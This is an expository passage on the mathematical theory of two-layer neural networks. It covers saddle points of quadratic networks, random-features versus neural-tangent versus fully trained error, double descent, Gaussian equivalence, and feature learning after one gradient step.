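The first step is to find the stationary points, where the gradient is zero. With the offset at its best value, these are the solutions of (B − WWᵀ)W = 0. At each one, WWᵀ is built from at most N eigenvectors of B, each with its own eigenvalue, so the network fits those eigenvalues exactly and leaves out the rest. With d = 450 and N = 45, there are more than 10⁶⁰ different sets of 45 eigenvalues, and only one of them is the best.

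All the other critical points are unstable, for one of two reasons. In the first case, the network uses fewer than N directions and has not learned some positive eigenvalue λᵢ of B. Adding a weight of size ε along eigenvector i then lowers the loss by 4λᵢε² to leading order. In the second, the network uses all N directions but has learned an eigenvalue λⱼ and missed a larger one, λᵢ. Tilting the weight vector for j slightly towards eigenvector i lowers the loss by 4(λᵢ − λⱼ)ε². In both cases the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the point is a saddle.

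A loss has the strict-saddle property if every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with strictly negative curvature in some direction. (The proposition in the main text of the 2019 study leaves out the exception for global minima; the appendix has it right.)

The rest of the proof uses this property to derive a result about SGD. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a single stationary point because L is a polynomial with bounded level sets. The starting points from which it converges to a strict saddle have zero total volume. Gradient flow therefore converges to a global minimum with probability one from a random start drawn from any distribution with a density. SGD with step size ε stays close to gradient flow over any fixed stretch of training time as ε goes to zero.

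In the theorem, each SGD step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps equals the sample size n, and the loss at each step is the true test error. With step size ε, training for time t takes t/ε steps. The theorem takes ε to zero and then t to infinity, so n also goes to infinity. The steps must be small because a network with too few neurons never fits the labels exactly. At the minimum, individual examples still have nonzero gradients, so the weights would keep fluctuating if the step size were fixed.

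### How long training takes

The theorem doesn't bound the training time, and its proof doesn't give a useful bound either. The curvature that the proof guarantees at a saddle is proportional to the smallest positive eigenvalue of B or the smallest gap between two different eigenvalues, whichever is less. For 450 eigenvalues drawn from the exponential distribution, that number averages about 0.00001. Most of this slowness is harmless, since confusing two nearly equal eigenvalues adds almost nothing to the network's loss. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish these saddles from ones where the loss is substantially higher.

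A simplified case shows what sets the pace. Suppose that W starts out aligned with the eigenvectors of B and that the offset always has its best value. If zᵢ is the strength that WWᵀ has acquired along eigenvector i, gradient flow gives

dzᵢ/dt = 16zᵢ(λᵢ − zᵢ).

If zᵢ starts small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λᵢ and then levels off at λᵢ, so the network learns large eigenvalues first. If λᵢ = 0, the equation becomes dzᵢ/dt = −16zᵢ², so zᵢ decays only as 1/t in these surplus directions. This agrees with the rates in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (2020) for networks with N ≥ d, where the loss eventually falls as 1/t² if the target has fewer than d neurons and exponentially otherwise.

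Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, proved a version of this picture without assuming an aligned start. Their target has r perpendicular directions, where r grows as a power of d with exponent less than one, and the jth direction has strength λⱼ = j^(−α). On a suitable time scale, which includes a factor log d, the network has almost no overlap with direction j before time 1/λⱼ and almost complete overlap afterwards. The error is then the share of the target in directions not yet learned. It drops suddenly as the network learns each direction, but the drops come at different times and add up to a smooth power law. For α = 1 the error behaves like 1/t + 1/N, so it falls in inverse proportion to training time until it reaches a floor set by the directions that N neurons cannot represent. The formula of Ghorbani and colleagues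 gives the same floor.

Ben Arous and colleagues also proved matching scaling laws for SGD with fresh samples and a step size of about 1/d, up to logarithmic factors. The 2019 theorem does not specify the step size. Their theorems require r to be much smaller than d, so they don't quite cover the proportional limit. In their simulation of that regime, with d = 3,200, a target of 2,400 neurons and α = 1, the loss again followed a power law.

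In their 2026 analysis of limited data, Martin and colleagues work out where gradient flow ends when there is a penalty on the size of the weights and n is much larger than d². If the network has at least as many neurons as the target, or at least d neurons, gradient flow subtracts the strength of the penalty from each eigenvalue of the target matrix and sets any negative result to zero. This end point no longer depends on the width, and the error goes to zero as the penalty does.

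### Exponential eigenvalues

In their test, Ghorbani and colleagues took B to be diagonal, with diagonal entries drawn independently from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The mean square of such an entry is 2, so T = 1/2, and the formulas for isotropic weights give the RF and NT errors.

For full training one needs the share of ‖B‖² that belongs to the largest eigenvalues. A fraction e^(−t) of exponential draws exceeds t, so the largest fraction ρ are those above t = ln(1/ρ). Integrating λ² over them and dividing by 2 gives

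full-training error = 1 − ρ(1 + t + t²/2), with t = ln(1/ρ).

At ρ = 0.1, t is 2.30 and the bracket is 5.95, so a tenth of the eigenvalues carry 60% of the target's variance. The normalised errors are:

| ρ | N at d = 450 | RF, isotropic weights | RF, matched weights | NT | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.033 |
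| 0.9 | 405 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.055 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The NT model and the trained network adjust the same number of first-layer weights, N·d, so their errors differ because of the choice of directions. The NT model needs about 212 neurons to reach the error that the fully trained network reaches with 45. The ratio of the NT model's error to the trained network's keeps growing as ρ approaches 1, because the trained network drops only the smallest eigenvalues, whose squares are tiny, while the NT model misses a random part of the whole target.

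The column for matched weights does not strictly satisfy the RF theorem's condition on the largest eigenvalue, because the largest of d exponential draws grows like ln d. The violation is small at d = 450, where the largest draw is typically 6.7 times the average. Ghorbani and colleagues also plot this curve.

### The simulations

The experiments used d = 450 and widths from N = 45 to N = 4,500 (ρ from 0.1 to 10). Ghorbani and colleagues trained the NT model and the full network with 200,000 steps of SGD, using 100 fresh examples per step and the best-fitting step size between 0.001 and 0.03 of those they tried. They fitted the RF model directly by least squares on 500,000 examples and averaged over ten draws of the random weights. They measured the test error on 10,000 new examples, enough to estimate it to within one or two per cent of its value.

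They call the agreement between theory and simulation excellent, judging from plots in which the points lie on the predicted curves; the study has no table of deviations. The check is still demanding, since the curves have no free parameters and differ by a factor of ten or more in places. For the RF and NT models, it also shows that 450 dimensions are enough for the limiting formulas to work. For the trained network, the formula is exact at d = 450, so the simulations instead test whether SGD gets close to the minimum in a reasonable time with a practical step size, and it did.

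Each SGD run used 20 million examples, about 99 times d², while a general quadratic function of 450 variables has only 101,475 second-order coefficients. A second plot shows the test errors of the NT model and the trained network as the number of examples grows, with the unlimited-data predictions as dashed lines. Each example is used once, so the horizontal axis measures training time as well as data. The curves therefore combine the error from having too few examples with the error from stopping too early, and they don't show how well either model could do if it reused a fixed data set.

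### Telling apart two Gaussian clouds

To check that the ranking isn't special to quadratic functions, Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, x is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance I − Δ for one class and I + Δ for the other. The classes have the same centre and differ only in shape, so no linear function of x can tell them apart. (For a general average covariance Σ in place of I, one replaces Δ by Σ^(−½)ΔΣ^(−½).)

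The eigenvalues of Δ are of order 1/√d, so ‖Δ‖² stays of order one. If they were much larger, the small differences across d directions would together make identification nearly certain, and if they were much smaller, no method could beat guessing.

All three models here use quadratic activations, so each computes c + xᵀMx for some matrix M. After choosing the best offset and the best overall scale, the expected squared error in predicting y is

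error = 1/(1 + S/2), where S = Tr(MΔ)²/‖M‖².

S is the squared length of Δ's projection onto M. It can't exceed ‖Δ‖², which it reaches when M is proportional to Δ. The models differ only in the matrices M available to them:

- For random features with σ(z) = z² − 1 and isotropic weights, S = (Tr(Δ)²/d)·ρ/(1 + ρ).
- For the NT model, S = (1 − E)‖Δ‖², where E is the NT model's normalised error on a quadratic target with B = Δ.
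- For the best network with N neurons, S is the sum of the N largest squared eigenvalues of Δ.

The RF entry in the paper's summary formula and on the poster has 1 + 2ρ instead of the 1 + ρ in the first line. The 1 + 2ρ contradicts the paper's general theorem, which gives 1 + ρ for this activation.

In the experiment, Δ was diagonal with entries drawn from 2/√d, 1.5/√d and 1/√d, so ‖Δ‖² is about 2.42. At ρ = 0.5 the predicted errors are 0.73 for random features, 0.62 for the NT model and 0.54 for the best network. The ranking is the same as before, but the gaps are smaller because the eigenvalues are similar, with T = 0.93. The simulations, run at d = 450 with 140,000 SGD steps, again followed the predicted curves.

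The evidence for full training is weaker here than for quadratic functions. The formula gives the error of the best network, and Ghorbani and colleagues expect SGD to find that network but did not prove it. They also describe the best network as strictly better than the NT model, but their formulas don't support this for every Δ, since the network has signed second-layer weights and Δ may have eigenvalues of both signs. If half the eigenvalues are positive and half negative, all equal in magnitude, the NT model captures a fraction 1 − (1 − ρ)² of ‖Δ‖², and the network captures only ρ.

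Once N reaches d, the NT model and the best network both have an error of 1/(1 + ‖Δ‖²/2), or 0.45 in the experiment. The Bayes-optimal error is lower, and making the network wider doesn't help. The paper notes this without explaining it. Let ℓ(x) be the log of the ratio of the probability densities of x under y = +1 and y = −1. When Δ is small, ℓ is approximately −xᵀΔx plus a constant, a quadratic function that a wide network can represent. But the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of y given x, tanh(ℓ/2), which flattens out near −1 and +1 when the evidence is strong. The output of a network with quadratic activations can't flatten out this way, so the network's best prediction is a multiple of ℓ, the best straight-line approximation to that curve.

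For large d, ℓ is close to Gaussian within each class, with mean ±‖Δ‖² and variance 2‖Δ‖². Averaging over that distribution gives a Bayes-optimal squared error of about 0.39 in the experiment, against 0.45 for the widest networks. The wide network still classifies as well as any classifier can in the limit, because its output has the same sign as ℓ.

### Reviews, other activations and wider networks

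All three published NeurIPS reviews of *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Network* (2019) were favourable, but Reviewer 2 raised a substantial objection, finding the comparison between RF and NT "not very meaningful" because the NT model reaches zero error at finite width only for special targets and trains far more parameters. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between the NT model and the trained network, which the same reviewer regarded, along with the comparison to RF, as the main contribution.

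Reviewer 1 raised the paper's score after the authors, in their reply, described possible extensions and gave evidence that the trends hold for non-quadratic activations. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer judged that the reply had answered the reviewers' questions and asked the authors to work it into the final version.

On the conference poster, Ghorbani and colleagues fit a quadratic function in 450 dimensions with ReLU networks, and the fully trained network still has a lower error than the NT model when N is below d. The theory provides no curve to compare with this experiment because it covers the activation σ(z) = z². With that activation, the network belongs to the same family as the target, so N = d neurons always suffice, and the loss depends on W only through WWᵀ. A finite ReLU network can only approximate a quadratic function, and the argument about stationary points doesn't apply to it.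 The experiment therefore supports the ranking of the methods but provides little evidence about the exact errors.

For N above d, Ghorbani and colleagues find no gap between the NT model and the trained network, because both fit every quadratic target exactly. They expect a gap to reappear at these widths for targets of higher degree. The NT model does fail on cubic targets at N = ρd, however large ρ is, but confirming the gap would also require a proof that gradient descent learns such targets at that width. The Eckart–Young theorem identifies the best network for a quadratic target, and it has no equally simple counterpart for cubic targets.

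## Samples proportional to the dimension: random features and the linear ceiling

With unlimited data, the only limit on a network is which functions its neurons can represent. A finite sample adds another limit, and when n is of order d it is usually the tighter one. This is clearest in the random features (RF) model, whose test error has an exact formula at every fixed N/d and n/d.

### The exact error of random features regression

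Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the formula for inputs and frozen weights that are uniform on spheres. The target is

f*(x) = β·x + h(x),

where h is a random function with no linear component, and the labels carry independent noise of variance τ². Write F₁² for the variance of the linear part and F⋆² for the variance of h. Ridge regression chooses the second-layer weights a by minimising the training error plus a penalty λ‖a‖².

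The activation matters only through μ₁ and μ⋆, where μ⋆² = E[σ(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁² is the variance of a neuron's nonlinear part. For the ReLU, μ₁² = 0.25 and μ⋆² ≈ 0.091. In the limit,

test error = F₁²·b + (F⋆² + τ²)·v + F⋆².

The coefficients b and v depend on N/d, n/d, μ₁/μ⋆ and λ/μ⋆². Mei and Montanari express them as ratios of polynomials in a quantity that solves two coupled equations.

In the formula, F⋆² is added to the noise variance τ², so the nonlinear part of the target disturbs the fit exactly as label noise of the same variance would. F⋆² also appears as a separate term, so the model learns none of the nonlinear part, and the error is at least F⋆² for any width, activation or λ.

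### Each neuron as a linear function plus noise

A simpler model has the same limiting error. Replace the output of neuron i by

uᵢ = μ₀ + μ₁(wᵢ·x) + μ⋆zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are standard Gaussians, independent of x and of each other and fresh for each input. This replacement is called Gaussian equivalence. A ReLU neuron becomes a linear neuron in which 27% of the variance is noise.

The replacement works even though σ(wᵢ·x) is a deterministic function of x and contains no noise. In high dimension, the nonlinear parts of different neurons are nearly uncorrelated with each other and uncorrelated with x. With n of order d, the sample is too small for the remaining structure to matter.

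The surrogate turns the problem into textbook regression. Take λ = 0 and N < n. With unlimited data, the best second-layer weights would leave the error

F₁²·g + F⋆², where g = (g + r)/(g + r + N/d) and r = μ⋆²/μ₁².

Here g is the share of the linear part that N noisy neurons miss. For the ReLU, r ≈ 0.363, which gives g = 0.45 at N = d and g = 0.14 at N = 3d.

Now let n be finite. In the surrogate, the label and the features are jointly Gaussian, so the label equals the best linear combination of the features plus a remainder independent of them. Fitting N coefficients to n such samples by least squares adds an error equal to the variance of the remainder times N/(n − N). The remainder includes the part of the target that the features cannot fit, so this error is positive even when the labels have no noise.

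This gives a decomposition into bias and variance. The bias is the error of the average predictor, where the average runs over many training sets with the first layer held fixed. Least squares is unbiased here, so the bias is the unlimited-data error above, and the rest is variance:

variance = (bias + τ²)·N/(n − N).

Mei and Montanari split the error differently. They average only over the label noise, so their bias term also includes the effect of the particular inputs drawn. Its coefficient b equals g·n/(n − N) and diverges at N = n, as does the variance.

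With a ridge penalty, or with N > n, the fit shrinks some combinations of neurons more than others. The variance keeps its form if an effective number of parameters K takes the place of N. Let s₁, …, s_N be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix μ₁²G + μ⋆²I, where G is the matrix of overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ. Then

K = Σᵢ (sᵢ/(sᵢ + c))², where c = λ + (c/n) Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + c).

If N < n and λ = 0, then c = 0 and K = N. If N > n, c is positive even without a penalty, because the smallest weights that fit the data shrink the weak directions. In this case, K is below n.

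### The peak at N = n

Suppose that n = 3d, the labels have no noise, the activation is the ReLU and the target is 73% linear and 27% nonlinear, as for a random ReLU network. The formulas give:

| N/d | Bias, λ = 0 | Variance, λ = 0 | Test error, λ = 0 | Test error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.37 | infinite | infinite | 0.54 |
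| 4 | 0.34 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| → ∞ | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Without a penalty, the error falls slightly as the first neurons are added, rises to infinity at N = n, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every label.

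The bias column has no peak, so the peak comes entirely from the variance. At N = n the matrix of features on the training set is square, and some combinations of neurons hardly vary across the training inputs. To fit the labels exactly, the model needs very large weights on these combinations, which vary by an ordinary amount on a fresh input. When N is much larger than n, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the smallest set no longer relies on the combinations that hardly vary.

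Near the threshold, the variance grows like n/|N − n| on either side for any activation. The same peak appears if N stays fixed and n increases past N, so adding data can make the model worse.

A ridge penalty makes large weights expensive. At N = 3d, the best λ lowers K from 3d to about 0.58d. The bias rises from 0.37 to 0.44, but the variance drops from infinity to 0.11. With the best λ at each width, the error falls steadily as N grows, and the peak is gone. Double descent in this model is a symptom of too little regularisation. (Trained quadratic networks have their own version of it, which depends on how their first layer moves.)

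Mei and Montanari's simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 follow the predicted curves. At these sizes the peak is high but finite.

### Proofs of Gaussian equivalence

Mei and Montanari could prove their formula because ridge regression has a closed-form solution, whose error is a function of a random matrix. Logistic regression and most other methods have no such solution. For these, several papers had relied on the assumption that the Gaussian surrogate gives the right answer.

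Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved this equivalence for a broad class of methods. The result requires a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, and n, N and d growing in proportion. The proof replaces the rows of true features with Gaussian ones, one training sample at a time, and shows that the total change in the training objective vanishes. The main tool for each replacement is a central limit theorem, by which a weighted sum of N weakly correlated neuron outputs is close to Gaussian if no single weight dominates. The training errors of the two models therefore have the same limit. The test errors do too, if the surrogate's objective has a limit that changes smoothly when two small terms are added to the objective.

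The theorem assumes an odd activation, which excludes the ReLU, and labels that depend on a single direction of the input. Hu and Lu regard the oddness assumption as a limitation of the proof. In their simulation with the ReLU, the true and surrogate errors already nearly coincide at d = 200 and n = 600, which supports this view.

Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, dropped the convexity assumption. They assume instead that a minimiser lies among the weight vectors for which the model's output on a fresh input is approximately Gaussian. For random features, this again means that no single neuron dominates.

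They also show that some such condition is necessary. Suppose the inputs have independent entries ±1, the weight vector has length one, and the loss is zero whenever the output is ±1. A model that copies one input coordinate then has zero training error. On Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, no such weight vector has training error close to zero once n is a large enough multiple of the number of features. Universality fails because the best weights pick out a direction in which the data are far from Gaussian.

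The guarantee for the test error needs extra conditions. If the model can fit all the labels, the theorem concerns the lowest test error among the weight vectors that nearly fit them, and an algorithm may find a vector with a higher test error. In simulations with n = 200 and a non-convex loss, the training and test errors still closely matched those of the Gaussian model.

The results also cover neural tangent features. That model has N·d trainable parameters, so its proportional regime has n of order d². But the first layer stays frozen in both cases, so neither theorem applies to a network that fully trains N = ρd neurons.

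### Why only the linear part is learnable

With d = 100 and n = 300, there are three labels for each coefficient of a linear function, but 300 labels can determine at most 6% of the second-order coefficients of a general quadratic. This fraction shrinks like 1/d as d grows with n/d fixed. If the quadratic part of a target has no special structure, the labels contain almost no usable information about it, and even less about the cubic and higher parts.

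A target network does have structure, but at a width of order d it still has far more weights than there are labels. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, concluded that the structure is useless at this sample size. They took a target with Gaussian random weights and width proportional to d, and computed the Bayes-optimal error when n is proportional to d. For inputs with independent entries and one hidden layer it is

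F₁²·m + F⋆², where m = (m + r)/(m + r + n/d) and r = (F⋆² + τ²)/F₁².

The same formula holds for a linear target of variance F₁² whose labels have extra noise of variance F⋆². The formula does not depend on the target's width. For the ReLU-like target in the table, it gives 0.37 at n = 3d and approaches a floor of 0.27 as n/d grows.

Ridge regression applied directly to the inputs attains this error when its penalty matches the noise-to-signal ratio r. Kernel regression, the infinite-width limit of random features, attains it too. In that limit the neurons' nonlinear parts act as a ridge penalty on the linear function, so the method regularises even at λ = 0. If the kernel comes from the same activation as a noiseless target, this built-in penalty is already optimal, so the two error columns in the table agree in the last row. A kernel that is more nonlinear than the target regularises too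 much, so the best λ is negative, about −0.24 in one example from Cui and colleagues.

Random features models of finite width have higher error than the Bayes-optimal predictor because the random first layer distorts the linear function to be learned. In the example, 1,000 features in 100 dimensions give an error of 0.44 with the best λ, compared with 0.37 for plain ridge regression, so the hidden layer makes predictions worse at this sample size.

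In simulations with one-hidden-layer targets (d = 500, 700 neurons, tanh activation), the results for ridge and kernel regression match the theoretical curves. Cui and colleagues also trained all the weights of a 1,500-neuron network with gradient descent, and it did not beat the bound. In classification, where the label is the sign of the target network's output, simple methods are not quite optimal, but logistic regression comes within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible error rate.

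The ceiling depends on the target being a wide random network. It doesn't apply to a single-neuron target, for which about d·log d samples can be enough. A smaller exception occurs when the target's second-layer weights share a sign and μ₂ is nonzero. The target then contains a multiple of ‖x‖², and on Gaussian inputs relatively few samples are enough to estimate that one coefficient. Mei and Montanari avoid this exception by placing the inputs on a sphere, and Cui and colleagues by giving the target odd activations.

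### From the replica calculation to a proof

Cui and colleagues derived the formula for the Bayes-optimal error with the replica method, which they could apply only by making two further conjectures. Both concern networks drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights given the data. The first is that the outputs of several such networks on a fresh input are jointly Gaussian. The second is that no neuron in such a network aligns with a neuron of the target, so all overlaps stay of order 1/√d and specialisation does not occur.

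The argument for Gaussian outputs uses the fact that, under Bayesian inference with the correct prior, a draw from the posterior has the same distribution as the target when averaged over data sets. A learned first layer therefore looks like a matrix of independent Gaussians, so the central limit theorem for random features still applies after training.

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, gave the first proof for networks with a trained hidden layer. It compares the network with the noisy linear model through the free entropy, the average log-probability of the data per sample, and bounds the gap by a constant times

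√[(1 + n/d)(n/N + n/d^(3/2) + 1/√d)].

When this vanishes, the optimal errors agree. But the term n/N vanishes only if the width N is much larger than the number of samples n, so with n proportional to d the theorem does not cover a width of order d, the case that Cui and colleagues had studied.

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, closed this gap. They replace the last hidden layer by a linear layer plus noise, show that the information the data carry about the weights hardly changes, and repeat until no hidden layer is left. If all the widths are of order d, the change is at most of order

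(1 + √(n/d) + n/d)/√d.

This vanishes when n grows more slowly than d^(3/2), which includes the case where n is proportional to d. The theorem holds for any fixed number of layers, with Gaussian weights and smooth odd activations, so the proof again does not cover the ReLU.

The 2025 theorem compares the best possible error on data labeled by the network with the best possible error on data labeled by the noisy linear model. It therefore doesn't establish that a linear method trained on the network's data attains the optimum. That part of the claim rests on a separate calculation of ridge regression's error. Cui and colleagues derived it heuristically, and they note that concurrent work made it rigorous in some settings. The conclusion still looks solid for odd activations, since the theorem and the calculation agree with each other and with the simulations.

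### Samples of order d²

Cui and colleagues expected the ceiling to lift once n reaches the order of d², when there are about as many labels as weights in the target. They tested this in a small simulation with 30 input dimensions and a 20-neuron target that used either a ReLU or an error-function activation. They trained all the weights of a 30-neuron student with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes.

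With n of order d², the student network's squared error fell to about 0.00001. The error of kernel regression was roughly 1,000 times larger, even with the best penalty. Kernel regression learned only the quadratic approximation to the target, and ridge regression learned only the linear one. An odd activation has no quadratic part, so a kernel method gains nothing over a linear one until n approaches d³.

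The target had 600 first-layer weights, and d² is 900, so the result is consistent with counting equations and unknowns. It also shows that an ordinary training algorithm can find the weights at this size. But thirty dimensions are too few to locate a threshold in n/d² or to tell whether training stays feasible as d grows. An exact theory for this sample size came later.

Gaussian equivalence also becomes less reliable at this scale. It still holds for ridge regression on random features, where *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) shows that a Gaussian model has the same limiting errors when n and N grow as powers of d. But Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found that with n and N of order d² the equivalence fails if the target depends on only a few directions and either the training loss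 or the test loss is not squared error.

Their simplest example is a target proportional to (u·x)² − 1 for a single direction u. The fitted model's output on a fresh input is a multiple of the target plus a Gaussian term, so its distribution is skewed. The Gaussian surrogate has the right mean and covariance, so it gives the correct squared error, but it gives the wrong misclassification rate, which depends on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues correct the surrogate by keeping the component along u exact and replacing only the rest with Gaussians, and prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a large class of targets and losses.

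## One gradient step on the first layer

When n is of order d, a network with a frozen first layer learns only the linear part of its target. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, asked what changes if the first layer moves just once. Their target depends on a single direction u of the input,

f*(x) = g(u·x), with u of length one,

the inputs are Gaussian, the labels may be noisy, and n, N and d grow in proportion. Training has two stages. One gradient step on n examples updates the first layer while the second stays at its random start. Ridge regression on n fresh examples then refits the second layer. The proofs need the fresh examples, because they keep the new features independent of the data used for the refit.

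Papers in this area normalise the network differently, which changes what a "large" step means. Ba and colleagues use f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where the entries of wᵢ have variance 1/d and the aᵢ have variance 1/N, so the output is close to zero at the start. With step size η, neuron i moves from wᵢ to

wᵢ + η aᵢ · (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) σ′(wᵢ·xₖ) xₖ,

where k runs over the training examples. The step sizes below all refer to this formula. The activation has mean zero and a nonzero μ₁.

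### A gradient of rank one

For Gaussian z the mean of σ′(z) equals μ₁. Replace σ′ in the update by this mean and drop f(xₖ), which is close to zero. Neuron i then moves to

wᵢ + ημ₁aᵢβ̂, with β̂ = (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ.

To a first approximation, all neurons move along the same vector β̂, each by an amount proportional to its own aᵢ, so the change in the weight matrix has rank one. Ba and colleagues proved that the part of the gradient this approximation neglects is smaller than the full gradient by a factor of order log²n/√n, measured by the largest singular value.

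The vector β̂ is a crude estimate of the target's linear part. Its mean is μ₁*u, where μ₁* = E[z g(z)] is the target's first Hermite coefficient, and sampling noise adds (d/n)E[y²] to its squared length. The squared cosine of the angle between β̂ and u is therefore

μ₁*²/(μ₁*² + (d/n)E[y²]).

For a noiseless tanh target with n = 4d, this is 0.79, and it tends to 1 as n/d grows. If μ₁* = 0, it is zero and the step gives no information about u.

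### When the direction stands out

The singular values of the starting weight matrix fill the interval from |1 − √ρ| to 1 + √ρ, with ρ = N/d. The vector of second-layer weights has length close to one, so the rank-one change has a single singular value,

θ = ημ₁√(μ₁*² + (d/n)E[y²]).

Ba and colleagues proved that the learned direction separates from the random bulk if θ > ρ^(1/4). The largest singular value of the updated matrix is then √((1 + θ²)(ρ + θ²))/θ, and the squared overlap of its singular vector with u is the squared cosine above times

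1 − (ρ + θ²)/(θ²(1 + θ²)).

Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk and its singular vector has no overlap with u in the limit. (Their theorem leaves the label noise out of E[y²]. It belongs there, and the corresponding formula of Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, includes it.)

When the network and target both use tanh, with N = d and n = 4d, an outlier singular value of the updated first-layer weights separates from the bulk at η ≈ 2.4. At η = 5, the outlier is at 2.55, the bulk ends at 2, and the squared overlap between the outlier's singular vector and u is 0.60.

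### Steps of constant size

The step's effect is visible in the spectrum only above the threshold, but the test error improves below it too. Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activations, a step of any constant size η > 0 lowers the limiting test error at every n/d and N/d, provided μ₁ and μ₁* are nonzero. The improvement goes to zero as N/d grows, since wide random features are already close to the best kernel method.

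When η is constant, one step moves each neuron by about 1/√N, which is small compared with its length of one. The neurons stay nearly perpendicular to each other, Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such steps, and the error cannot fall below that of the best linear predictor. In simulations with d = 512, averaged over 50 runs, the errors followed the predicted curves. They also did so for a ReLU network trained for 50 steps of size 0.2, although the theorem does not cover ReLU. After longer training, the equivalence can fail.

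### Steps of order √N

If η grows like √N, each neuron moves a distance comparable to its own length. Gaussian equivalence no longer holds, and Ba and colleagues could not compute the error exactly. They instead bounded it from above by constructing a good second layer by hand.

Suppose n/d is large, so that β̂ points almost along u. The aᵢ are random, so for any number k some neurons have moved by about k along u. Averaging many of these neurons cancels the random parts of their weights and leaves a smooth function of u·x. The error of the best such average is

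τ = min over k of E[(g(z) − E_ξ σ(kz + ξ))²], with z and ξ independent standard Gaussians.

For bounded activations, a suitable ridge penalty and large enough n/d, the squared error after the refit is at most 10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n) for some constant C. If σ and g are both the error function erf, then E_ξ erf(kz + ξ) = erf(kz/√3), so k = √3 reproduces the target. In that case τ = 0 and the error falls at least as fast as d/n. For tanh, τ is small but positive, and Ba and colleagues proved that the error still drops below the linear bound. Simulations for erf with d = 1,024 and N = 2,048, at step sizes from 1 to √N, illustrate the separation.

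The proof covers only some pairs of σ and g, because the bound is vacuous unless 10τ is below the variance of the target's nonlinear part. The two worked examples, erf and tanh, are also nearly linear. The best linear predictor already has a normalised error of 0.086 for erf and 0.069 for tanh, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Between the two step sizes

What happens between the two regimes follows from a count of sizes. Expand the updated neuron's output in powers of its shift. The degree-k term is proportional to (β̂·x)ᵏ, and neuron i carries it with weight (ηaᵢ)ᵏ. With η = N^α, the N weights together form a vector of length about

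√N · (η/√N)ᵏ = N^(kα − (k−1)/2).

The term affects the fit only if this length grows with N, which requires α > (k − 1)/(2k). The linear feature affects the fit when α > 0, the quadratic feature when α > 1/4, and the cubic feature when α > 1/3. Features of every degree affect it when α ≥ 1/2.

Moniri and colleagues proved this and derived exact formulas for the drops in training error, and for the first two drops in test error. In the limit, the error is constant between thresholds and drops at each one. The second drop in test error is proportional to μ₁*⁴ times the square of the target's quadratic coefficient, so the network learns the quadratic part only through the direction that the linear part revealed.

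Moniri and colleagues tested this with n = 1,000, N = 500, d = 300 and a shifted ReLU. One data set had labels u·x plus noise of variance one. The other replaced the noise with a quadratic function of u·x that had the same variance. The errors on the two data sets began to diverge around α = 1/4, as predicted. But at this sample size, the range of α from 1/4 to 1/3 corresponds to η from 5.6 to 10, less than a factor of two. The errors also declined within ranges where the theory predicts they are constant. They note that convergence to the limit can be slow.

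### The exact error after a large step

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) replaced the upper bound for the largest step with a formula in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. They model the updated first layer as random weights plus a spike along β̂. The rest of the gradient is no longer negligible at this step size, and they treat it as extra randomness that increases the variance of the random weights.

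Let κ be the component of the input x along the spike. For a given κ, Gaussian equivalence still holds, and a neuron acts like a constant plus a linear function of x plus noise, with all three coefficients depending on κ. After the refit, the network can therefore fit nonlinear functions of κ, but only linear functions of the other directions.

The replica method then gives the test error through a finite set of scalar equations. Simulations of the original network with d = 2,000 agree closely with the solution. On a sine target, the network does better than the best linear predictor, which has a normalised error of 0.149.

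The formula also implies that one step limits what the network can fit, even if the gradient uses unlimited data. If all second-layer weights start out equal, all neurons shift by the same amount, and the refit can only combine two fixed functions of κ. Any part of g that those functions can't fit remains as error. Starting the second layer with m different values generally gives 2m functions to combine. The Gaussian aᵢ of Ba and colleagues already differ from one another.

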